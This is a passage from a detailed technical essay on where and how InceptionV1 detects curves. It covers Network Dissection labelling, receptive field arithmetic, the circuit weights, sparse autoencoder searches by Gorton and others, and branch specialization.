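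The evidence is also thinner from mixed4a onwards because the published survey stops at mixed3b. *Branch Specialization* acknowledges having no full taxonomy of mixed4a. In his talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. If about 850 of those were in the first five layers, the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in later layers. Bozoukov adds that superposition seems to be common in mixed4a to mixed4e, which would make a neuron-by-neuron search there less reliable. No comparable search has shown that the layers after mixed4a lack curve detectors.

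### Network Dissection

A hand survey is slow and depends on the judgement of a few people, so an automatic method has obvious appeal. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, offered one three years before the OpenAI survey. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts of objects and materials. It also has labels for scenes, textures and colours. The method then compares those regions with the regions where a unit, meaning a single neuron, is most active:

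1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For every concept, measure how well the marked area matches the labelled area across the whole set of images.

The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that is both active and labelled divided by the area that is active, labelled or both. A unit that was active on exactly the labelled regions would score 1. Bau and colleagues matched each unit to its highest-scoring concept and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the score was above 0.04.

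Bau and colleagues reported results for all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts emerged in the fifth. However, the automatic labels were less reliable in the early layers. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for only 37% in the first layer, against 71% in the fifth. They accepted labels written by people for 82% and 91%, respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures matched good interpretations for only a minority of the units.

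This vocabulary is a serious problem for curve detectors. Broden has no category for simple shapes, so the best possible label for a curve neuron is something that often contains curves. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top". The ten curve neurons in mixed3b differ mainly in orientation, which these labels were not designed to capture.

The low threshold makes such mistakes easy. In a made-up example, a curve neuron's active area totals 100,000 pixels, clocks cover 60,000, and the two overlap in 8,000. The union is 152,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.053. If no other concept scores higher, the method labels the neuron a clock detector, even though 92% of its active area lies outside clocks.

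The OpenAI group found errors of this kind in Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b. Many units that looked like familiar types, including curve, boundary and eye detectors, had labels for other things with which they were only weakly correlated, often objects that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. Unit 372's best match was "cat", but the unit appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. The group was judging these units from example photographs, so some of its own descriptions could be wrong. For curves, though, its other tests make the hand label much more credible than the automatic one.

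*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method more generally. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues display reach an IoU of only 30%, they give no further explanation for the 0.04 threshold, and overlap alone can't show whether removing the unit would change the network's behaviour. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This is a fair defence for comparing whole networks, which was their main purpose, but it doesn't help establish what one unit in mixed3b detects.

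Because 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, the 0.5% threshold would also exclude more than nine tenths of its activations, including nearly all the weak ones that the OpenAI group took care to examine.

### Automatic labelling in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have largely removed the fixed vocabulary. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes the field's move to language models that write their own descriptions. MILAN trained a small network to describe the images that most excite a unit, and Describe-and-Dissect used existing language models for the same task. Other work kept the labelled regions but split a unit's activation range into five parts and explained each one separately, so the explanations no longer depended only on the strongest responses.

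The most flexible systems are agents that run their own experiments. One of them, MAIA, is a language model with tools. In the version that *AnyBottle* (2026) uses, it can retrieve the photographs that excite a unit most, generate new images from a written description, edit existing images, and measure how strongly the unit responds to the results. It has 25 rounds to test and revise its hypothesis before it must give a label. If the top photographs were all of clocks, for example, the agent could remove the hands and numerals and check whether the unit still fired. The OpenAI group followed a similar process by hand.

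Other current methods seem less suited to early layers. In one procedure in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives written captions of image patches, each with the unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and has to infer what the unit detects. The captions describe things like a lush, grassy field or white clouds in a blue sky. If a caption omits the angle of an edge or the direction a curve bends, the language model cannot recover it. Ten curve detectors could easily get the same label, or labels for ten different objects.

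Researchers have also studied other parts of networks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tested its labels on channels after the fourth residual block of two ResNets, a later family of image classifiers, and on sparse autoencoder features from another type of model. *LINE* (2026) labels units in convolutional networks and transformers without extra training, so it could in principle run on mixed3b.

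The best evidence that automatic descriptions can deal with edges and shapes comes from neuroscience. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generated short descriptions of neurons in two areas of the macaque visual system, V1 and V4, using computer models that predict each neuron's responses. The descriptions ranged from oriented edges in V1 to combinations of form, colour and texture in V4. To test the descriptions, the researchers generated images from them. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, these images produced responses above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Results for V1 neurons were similar. But this mainly shows that the descriptions name something that excites the neuron. A description of clocks might pass the same test for 3b:379, because pictures of clocks excite it.

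An automatic survey of InceptionV1 now looks practical, and it could extend to mixed4a and beyond, where the published lists stop. Checking its labels would be harder. They could be compared with the hand-made families, but the group had low confidence in many of those. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found a related problem with an agent that analyses circuits. The agent's explanations looked competitive when compared with those of human experts, but the apparent agreement hid deeper problems. For curves, a better check would be to draw them at many angles and see whether each label predicts the unit's response.

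### Why mixed3b became the standard answer

The curve detectors in mixed3b became the standard example because they are the cleanest. Those in conv2d2 are mixed with nested curves and combed lines, those in mixed3a have echoes, and those in mixed4a may detect cups and pans. Olah and colleagues introduced the subject with mixed3b for good reason, and the group later tested the ten neurons there, which are now far better documented than the other curve detectors.

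The cleanest curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to curves at one orientation and to little else, are in mixed3b. The place to start looking for the first neurons tuned to the orientation of a curve is two layers earlier, in conv2d2.

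## What receptive fields and weights say about where curves can be detected

The OpenAI survey found no curve detectors before conv2d2, and the ones it found there were tiny. This is partly due to the network's design, regardless of training. A neuron can't distinguish a curve from a line if its receptive field is so narrow that the piece of the curve inside it is practically straight. The width of the receptive field can be calculated for every layer. The weights provide a second kind of evidence because they show how the network builds later curve detectors from earlier ones.

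### The width of each layer's receptive field

Written as a formula, the rule for the field's width is:

new width = old width + (k − 1) × spacing

Here k is again the width of the filter or pooling window. The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions on the grid the filter runs over, and it equals the product of all earlier strides.

The receptive field is 7 pixels wide in conv2d0 and 11 after the first pooling step, where the fields of neighboring units are spaced 4 pixels apart. Conv2d1 has 1 × 1 filters, so its field is still 11 pixels wide. Conv2d2 has 3 × 3 filters, which widen the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. The second pooling step increases the width to 27 pixels and the spacing to 8. From there until the next pooling step, each 3-wide filter adds 16 pixels to the width and each 5-wide filter adds 32.

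*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* states the rule in the opposite direction, from one neuron down to the pixels. At each step down, the new width is stride × current width + k − stride. For a conv2d2 neuron this gives widths of 3, 3, 7 and finally 19, which agrees with the forward calculation.

In the mixed layers, the width of a neuron's receptive field depends on its branch. Mixed3a neurons have fields 27, 43 and 59 pixels wide in the 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches, respectively. A neuron in mixed3b's 5 × 5 branch, where Gorton notes that the curve detectors are concentrated, takes input from all three, through paths that cover widths of 59, 75 and 91 pixels. By convention, its receptive field is the widest of these, 91 pixels. But if the early curve detectors that feed it are in mixed3a's 3 × 3 branch, they supply information from a region only 75 pixels wide.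 The widest path runs through the 5 × 5 branches of both layers, and Bozoukov gives an example of a circuit that links the 5 × 5 branches of successive layers.

Two details can confuse anyone who checks these numbers. Szegedy and colleagues give the network's receptive field as 224 × 224, but they mean the size of the input image. PyTorch's copy of the network has 3 × 3 filters where the original has 5 × 5 ones, and no neuron in its layer corresponding to mixed3b has a field wider than 59 pixels.

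### How far a curve bends within the field

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b prefer a radius of around 60 pixels. To see how much of that curvature is available to a neuron, take an arc that crosses the whole field and draw a straight line between its ends. The largest gap between the arc and the line is

s = r − √(r² − (w/2)²)

where r is the radius of the curve and w is the width of the field. This is Pythagoras' theorem: the radius is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and half the field's width is one of the short sides. For conv2d2, half the width is 9.5 pixels, so s = 60 − √(3,600 − 90.25), or about 0.8 pixels.

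| Stage | Width of filter or window | Input spacing | Field width | Bend at radius 60 | Bend at radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| pooling | 3 | 4 | 27 | 1.5 | whole circle fits |
| mixed3a, 3 × 3 branch | 3 | 8 | 43 | 4.0 | whole circle fits |
| mixed3a, 5 × 5 branch | 5 | 8 | 59 | 7.8 | whole circle fits |
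| mixed3b, 5 × 5 branch, through mixed3a's 3 × 3 | 5 | 8 | 75 | 13.2 | whole circle fits |
| mixed3b, 5 × 5 branch, through mixed3a's 5 × 5 | 5 | 8 | 91 | 20.9 | whole circle fits |

(All values except the first column of numbers are in pixels.)

A curve of radius 60 bends by only 0.8 pixels across conv2d2's receptive field, which is hard to detect at that layer. Conv2d2's filters take conv2d1's edge channels as input, and many of these tolerate small shifts in an edge's position, so a displacement of less than a pixel mostly disappears. The edge's direction also changes little. A conv2d2 filter covers three positions in a row, 4 pixels apart, and the curve turns by only about 8 degrees between the first and the last. A curve of radius 10 turns by about 47 degrees over the same distance and bends by 7 pixels across the field. So conv2d2 can contain detectors for tiny curves, but at radius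 60 its neurons can do little more than detect edges.

The design therefore sets an earliest layer only for curves of a given size. An arc with a radius of 5 pixels bends by about 1.4 pixels within a 7-pixel field, so a conv2d0 filter could in principle be a template for one. Conv2d1 is more restricted than its width suggests, because a 1 × 1 filter combines channels at a single position and can't arrange edges along an arc. It could still pass on the output of a curve detector in conv2d0 if there were one. InceptionV1 has no curve detectors in these two layers partly because of its training.

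By the same arithmetic, a full circle of radius 60 is 120 pixels across, too wide for the receptive field of any neuron in mixed3b. The next pooling step widens the largest field to 107 pixels and doubles the spacing to 16, so mixed4a's 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 branches reach 139 and 171 pixels. This fits the earlier finding that mixed3b's curve detectors combine into a large circle detector in mixed4a.

These widths are upper limits, since pixels near the middle of a field have more influence than those at the edge. For example, if two 3-wide filters are applied in sequence to a row of pixels, a neuron in the second layer has a field of five pixels, connected to it by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths respectively. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) found that influence follows a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical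 one.

For a shallow arc of radius r crossing a field of width w, the bend is roughly w²/8r, so halving the width divides the bend by about four. If only the middle half of each field counted, the bend at radius 60 would fall from 21 pixels to about 4.5 on the widest path to mixed3b, and from 0.8 to 0.2 in conv2d2. Mixed3b would keep its advantage, but the numbers are better for comparing layers than for drawing an exact boundary. They also can't show that a layer contains a curve detector, because every layer after mixed3b has a wide enough field, and so do many mixed3b neurons that detect something else.

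### How early curve detectors feed the full ones

The weights show how the network uses its receptive fields. Each neuron in mixed3a has 25 weights to each neuron in mixed3b's 5 × 5 branch, one for each position in a 5 × 5 grid.

Olah and colleagues looked at the weights between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve the later neuron detects, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The full detector is therefore excited by every point along the arc where the early detector finds a piece of curve running in the right direction. Olah and colleagues describe this as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

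Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. An early detector whose orientation is slightly off often has stronger positive weights on the side of the arc that it matches better.

This last pattern may be important because the grid is coarse. Its positions are 8 pixels apart, so its outer columns are 16 pixels from the centre. Over that distance, a curve of radius 60 drops by only about 2 pixels, a quarter of a grid step, while its direction turns by about 15 degrees. The positions of the weights therefore give little information about a curve that large, and the early detectors' orientations have to supply much of it. The visible arc in the weights fits tighter curves better, which is consistent with the wide range of radii these neurons respond to.

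The negative weights probably explain why the echoes disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early detector has an activation of 10 for a curve in its own orientation and 2 for one in the opposite orientation. A full detector for upward curves adds the activation of the upward early detector and subtracts that of the downward one. An upward curve then gives 10 − 2 = 8, and a downward curve gives 2 − 10 = −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. The real neuron 3b:379 behaves similarly. Its most negative values before the ReLU come from curves turned well away from its preferred orientation.

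Curve detectors receive input from early curve detectors and line detectors, along with many smaller connections from other features. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. With 256 neurons in mixed3a and 25 positions for each, a curve detector has 6,400 combined weights, and many small ones can add up to a noticeable effect. The weights make a strong second function unlikely but, like the hand-labelled photographs, don't rule out a weak one.

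*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* objects to what it calls "composition-by-parts", a common reading of such circuits in which an eye detector consists of curve detectors, a curve detector consists of line detectors, and so on. It puts more emphasis on inhibition from the surroundings. The curve circuit gives some support to this objection, because the positive weights alone would explain why 3b:379 responds to its preferred curve, but not why it ignores the opposite one.

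### The ReLU that the combined weights leave out

None of the 25 weights in these diagrams exists as a single number in the network. Olah and colleagues calculate each one from the two stages of the 5 × 5 branch, which starts with 32 small filters:

combined weight = sum over the 32 small filters of (1 × 1 weight) × (5 × 5 weight)

This would be exact if each small filter passed on its result unchanged, but each one has its own ReLU, which can change the meaning of a negative combined weight.

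Take an upward and a downward early detector with activations of 2 and 5, and combined weights of +1 and −1 to a full detector. The combined weights predict a contribution of 2 − 5 = −3. There are at least two ways to build those weights:

- One small filter subtracts the downward activation from the upward one and gets −3. The ReLU changes this to 0, so the full detector receives nothing.
- Two small filters carry the activations separately, and the full detector adds the first and subtracts the second. It receives −3.

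The downward detector can cancel the upward detector's push in both arrangements, but it can drive the full detector below its resting value only in the second. The combined weights are identical, so they can't distinguish the two cases. However, opposing curves push 3b:379 far below zero, so at least some of the inhibition seems to reach it. One could measure how much by running photographs through the network and comparing the actual inputs with those the combined weights predict.

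### Weights that rotate with the orientation

If the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, their weights should be rotated copies too. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance. For the neurons, it means that rotating the image has the same effect as swapping the neurons' activations around:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of neuron activations, and g is a rotation, which turns the image on the left side of the equation and reorders the list on the right. For the weights, this symmetry means that the connection from neuron a to neuron b matches the connection from a rotated copy of a to an equally rotated copy of b, once the grid of weights is rotated by the same angle.

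They illustrated this with four early and four full curve detectors, each rotated a quarter turn from the next. Each pairing of an early detector with a full one has its own grid of weights, which makes 16 grids. The four grids that join matching orientations have positive weights along the curve, while the grids that join different orientations are inhibitory. The arc of weights rotates with the curve from one full detector to the next.

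Olah and colleagues chose these four because their weights were clean and evenly spaced, so the example shows the pattern at its clearest. It is also the easiest case geometrically, because a 5 by 5 grid fits exactly onto itself after a quarter turn but not after a turn of, say, 36 degrees. The ten curve detectors aren't evenly spaced either, so most pairs can match only approximately.

Even so, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because nothing in training required the weights to have this symmetry. It is also better evidence for a family than similar-looking optimised images, since it shows that the network builds the members the same way.

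Olah and colleagues then trained a separate network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but its mixed3b layer contained curve detectors, along with several other families also found in InceptionV1. The design guaranteed rotated copies, but training determined which features were copied, and these again included curves.

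### Writing the curve detectors by hand

A more demanding test of an explanation of the weights is to build the detectors from it. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The program calculated the weights from the group's account of the algorithm, without copying them from InceptionV1 or training a network.

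Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors, then into detectors for lines and early curves, and finally into detectors for full curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it detects. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, too many to choose one at a time, but the task is manageable because a single pattern of weights can be rotated for every orientation.

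The hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits* respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is harder to meet than explaining existing weights plausibly. If the researchers had misunderstood an important step, their hand-written weights would probably have produced neurons that failed on simple drawings.

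The natural curve detectors largely ignore colour and texture, but the hand-written neurons did so less well. Another circuit that Olah and colleagues describe suggests why. In InceptionV1, neurons that respond to one colour above another, whatever the two colours are, excite a detector for horizontal lines, and neurons that respond to colours side by side inhibit it. This helps the detector respond to a line between any two colours. A program that reproduces only the geometry leaves out such connections, which may account for part of the long tail of weights that the group couldn't explain.

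Olah described the experiment as a "clean room" reimplementation. In software engineering, that normally means the people who write the new program have never seen the original code, but the people who wrote these curve detectors by hand had spent months studying InceptionV1's weights. That doesn't make the detectors work less well, but they test only whether the group's algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. InceptionV1 could still do part of the job differently.

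### Detection spread over several layers

Neurons' responses can show that mixed3a and mixed3b both contain curve detectors, but not how the two sets are related. The mixed3b detectors might copy the earlier ones, each through a single positive weight in the middle of the grid. They might build curves from lines again, without using the mixed3a curve detectors, or they might refine the output of those detectors. Neurons built in these three ways could respond very similarly to drawn curves, so distinguishing them requires examining the weights between the layers. In InceptionV1, the weights mainly support the third possibility, though the mixed3b detectors also use some input from line detectors.

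*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the group's article on the ten mixed3b neurons, suggests that the nested-curve detectors in conv2d2 help the later neurons tolerate a wide range of radii. It also traces combing, the preference for short lines at right angles to the curve, partly to conv2d2's combed edges. Combing might help detect objects such as spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues did not clearly favour any of the explanations, but if combing is a side effect, one of the most visible traits of the mixed3b neurons results from how the network builds curve detectors from features two layers earlier.

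Other work suggests that a series of layers can be enough to join small pieces of an outline into a whole. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that AlexNet could in principle do this even though it has no feedback, meaning that its later layers don't send signals back to earlier ones. Researchers had traditionally assumed that feedback was necessary. InceptionV1 also has no feedback when it processes an image, so any joining of edges into curves has to happen as signals pass from earlier layers to later ones.

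## Searching by neuron, by direction and by branch

The hand survey and most of the work on the weights examined neurons one at a time. This suits the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to little besides curves. But it misses any curve feature stored in a combination of neurons, and it counts two features as one when they share a neuron. Searching for directions finds more curve detectors in mixed3b, and dividing the layer into its branches gives a more precise location.

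### How neurons share features

Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Its optimised images show cat faces, furry legs and the fronts of cars. Because cats and cars appear as separate things in these images, Olah and colleagues conclude that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property they share. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

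The way InceptionV1 handles cars may explain these neurons. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, which is called superposition. Someone searching neuron by neuron would therefore find the car detector in mixed4c but lose the feature one layer later, although the network still carries it.

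A toy example shows how features can share neurons, with three neurons representing four features. Suppose each of three neurons detects a different breed of dog, with an activation of 10 for its own breed and 0 for the others, and a car gives all three an activation of 4. A later neuron can detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 10, which gives 2 for a car and 0 for a dog. Another can detect the first breed by taking the first activation and subtracting half of each of the other two, which gives 10 for that breed and 0 for a car. This method fails when several of these things appear at once. For example, two dogs of different breeds would give the car detector a value of 10.

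Olah and colleagues think networks have features share neurons to save neurons, and that this works as long as those features rarely appear together. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has neurons if a little interference between them is acceptable.

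### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are directions, there has to be some way of finding the right ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction in the layer, and each f(x) is a feature activation, the amount of that direction present in x. The autoencoder calculates every f(x) much as a neuron would, by taking a weighted sum of the layer's activations, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce a loss with two parts:

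loss = (squared error of the approximation) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second part is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, and we would learn nothing.

Suppose a curve gives one neuron an activation of 3 and another an activation of 4. If all feature directions have length 1, two features that each copy one neuron can reproduce this with activations that add up to 7. A single feature whose direction points towards (3, 4) can reproduce it with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. So when neurons tend to fire together in fixed proportions, the penalty favours one feature for the combination.

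### Gorton's missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on each of the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in every ImageNet training image. Each autoencoder processed about five billion activations. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations to use less computation on the small ones. The autoencoders had two features per neuron in conv2d0, four in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight in the mixed layers. To save more computation, Gorton used only the 3 × 3 branch of mixed3a and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b. The 5 × 5 branch has 96 neurons, so its autoencoder had 768 features.

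Some of these features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no neuron prefers, filling several gaps in the family of ten.

A combination of neurons can prefer an orientation that none of them prefers individually. For example, two neighbouring curve neurons might each have an activation of 10 at their own preferred orientation, 2 at the other's and 7 halfway between. Their sum would be 12 at either preferred orientation and 14 halfway between, so a feature that adds the two activations and subtracts 12 would respond only to curves in between. The new features might work like this, or they might rely more on neurons outside the family, such as the double curve neurons.

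One of those, 3b:359, is Gorton's most striking example. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves, and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose.

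One would expect this if the two curves excite 3b:359 along with different sets of other neurons. Representing the left curve by a shared double curve feature plus an extra feature for the other neurons corresponds to the 7 in the earlier example, and using one direction for the whole pattern corresponds to the 5. A stronger penalty makes that difference more important. The trend is therefore good evidence that the layer's activations distinguish the two curves even though 3b:359 alone does not. It is weaker evidence that the double curve feature is an error, because the penalty would favour single curves whether or not later layers treat the two separately.

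The autoencoder also split neurons that have little to do with curves. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples that seemed representative, without trying to prove that they are. The paper shows some of the new curve features and doesn't count them all. The drawn curves are good evidence of what those features respond to, but the features haven't had the hand labelling that 3b:379 received. The search for missing curve detectors concentrated on mixed3b. A similar search of conv2d1 or mixed4a might change both the number of known detectors and the range of layers where they are found.

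### Thirty neurons in one branch

A neuron's branch is a more specific location than its layer. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues report that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5 × 5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 10⁻²⁰.

The calculation treats the 30 neurons as if someone had placed them in the layer at random. The first has 96 chances in 480 of being in the branch. If it is, 95 of the remaining 479 places are in the branch, and so on:

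(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³

Voss and colleagues make a similar calculation for mixed3a. All nine of its detectors for black and white versus colour are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The same method gives a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, below their published upper bound of 10⁻⁸.

These tiny numbers depend on each neuron's place being independent of the others', apart from the places already taken. That isn't realistic for curve detectors, which are roughly rotated copies of one another and need much the same inputs. The 1 × 1 filters at the start of a branch supply all its neurons, so filters useful for one curve detector are likely to be useful for the next. If the 30 neurons fell into five groups (curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes), and each group had to go into a branch as a whole, the chance of all five being in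 the 5 × 5 branch would be about 1 in 3,000. If all 30 had to stay together, it would be 1 in 5.

Voss and colleagues would presumably agree that the neurons aren't independent, since they explain the grouping by a feedback loop. During training, the first part of a branch comes to supply features useful to the second part, and the second part comes to rely on the features it gets from the first. The calculation rules out random scattering, but it can't distinguish this feedback loop from other reasons for related neurons to gather in one place.

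Another reason is filter size, since the widest filters suit large curves. Voss and colleagues recognise this confound but reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if filter size were the full explanation, one would expect curves in mixed3a's 5 × 5 branch and colour in mixed3b's. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because mixed3a's curve detectors are less developed and smaller filters may be enough for them.

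The evidence that branching itself matters is stronger for colour than for curves. The first two layers of AlexNet have two branches with filters of the same size, and training reliably puts black-and-white edge filters in one and colour detectors in the other. The same split appears in other networks with two early branches, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Even in InceptionV1, whose first layers have no branches, the strongest pattern in the weights between the first two convolutions separates colour from black and white. Voss and colleagues suggest that branches make an existing division visible. For curves, they report only anecdotally that specialised branches seem to be common.

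PyTorch's copy of the network would be a good place to test whether filter size explains why curve detectors are concentrated in one branch. The copy mistakenly uses 3 × 3 filters in its 5 × 5 branch, so they are no larger than the filters in the 3 × 3 branch. If the copy's curve detectors were still concentrated in one of these two branches, filter size couldn't be the reason.

### Features that cross the branches

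Gorton originally trained on single branches, believing that a feature would probably stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Gorton later trained on all of mixed3b, in an added appendix, and found that this was wrong. The feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch has only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features have almost none. Curve detectors are among the most concentrated, so the result partly supports Voss and colleagues.

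The two findings are compatible because they concern different units. A curve neuron belongs to one branch, but a curve direction can combine neurons from all four. According to Gorton, the features from the first experiment remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch misses others. The claim that curve detection is in the 5 × 5 branch is therefore true of neurons but only mostly true of directions.

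Bozoukov searched the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with a different kind of sparse autoencoder, which keeps the 32 largest feature activations at each position and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion activations from a whole layer, with 16 features per neuron. The 5 × 5 branch seems to specialise in complex shapes in mixed4a, in animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and increasingly in particular species by mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d tend towards the 1 × 1 branch.

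Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full list of features, and the specialisation is only partial. One animal feature in mixed4c has about 40% of its norm (the length of its direction) in the 5 × 5 branch. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. But length grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would have a 5 × 5 part about 35% as long as the whole. If the 40% is a ratio of lengths, this feature is barely more concentrated in the branch than an evenly spread one. For mixed3b, the equivalent baselines are 20% of the neurons and 45% of the length, and Gorton's 80% is far above both.

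### Cutting a continuous family into pieces

Sparse autoencoders have their own assumption, that features are separate directions, but a curve's orientation varies continuously. As a curve rotates, the activations in mixed3b change gradually, and the activations for all orientations together form a closed loop in the layer's 480-dimensional space. Researchers call such a shape a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the term is partly convention and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

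In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle, the simplest loop. Two coordinates are enough to describe any point on a circle, but autoencoders with more features divided it into smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of arcs.

To see why, suppose n features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. Representing a point on the circle halfway between two neighbouring features takes both features, and their activations add up to 1/cos(180°/n). That is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Adding features therefore lowers the penalty, but by less each time.

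If curves in mixed3b behave like this, the number of curve features an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many spare features it has. There would then be no single count of curve detectors in mixed3b for directions, although there would still be one for neurons. An autoencoder may also give an incomplete list of what a layer contains, because features used for a common manifold are not available for rarer things. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered only 3 million distinct ones, because most of the rest went to a single manifold.

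They don't claim that this happens in real networks. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped cutting the shape into ever smaller pieces. Curves in photographs vary in clarity and contrast, which probably makes the activations vary in a similar way, so splitting curves very finely may have had little benefit for Gorton's autoencoder. Counting the curve features in autoencoders of several sizes, all trained on mixed3b, would show whether larger ones split curves more finely.

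Bhalla and colleagues distinguish between two ways of representing a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features acts as a set of coordinates for the whole shape. In *tiling*, different features cover different regions, as the ten curve neurons do. Autoencoders trained on language models fell between the two, using many partly overlapping features, a pattern the researchers call *dilution*. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why two training runs often find different features, since there are many equally good ways to tile the same shape. Two lists of curve directions from mixed3b could therefore differ and both be right. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of this research by Goodfire, the company behind it, recommends interpreting such features in groups.

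### Learning the family as one object

Another approach is to look for the whole family from the start. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on mixed3b. The model takes the activations for one image and predicts those for 32 versions of it (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers that describe how its pattern changes as the image is rotated or mirrored.

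Comparing the blocks reveals a feature's symmetry. The blocks for a curve feature match again only after a full turn, while those for a line feature match after half a turn. When Gorton grouped features that were similar after some rotation or reflection, the clusters largely agreed with the families that people had made by hand. This gives those families only some support, because the similarity measure already treats rotated copies as alike. More surprisingly, the cluster of corners and divots formed a spectrum from angular to curved, so shape, like orientation, may be continuous in this layer.

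*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a block of directions as a feature. Its block-sparse featurizers allow only a few blocks to be active at once, but within an active block every direction can contribute any positive or negative amount. The size of the block's output indicates whether the feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which variant it is.

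They first tested the method on artificial data made by adding known shapes together. The blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not that the assumption is true of InceptionV1.

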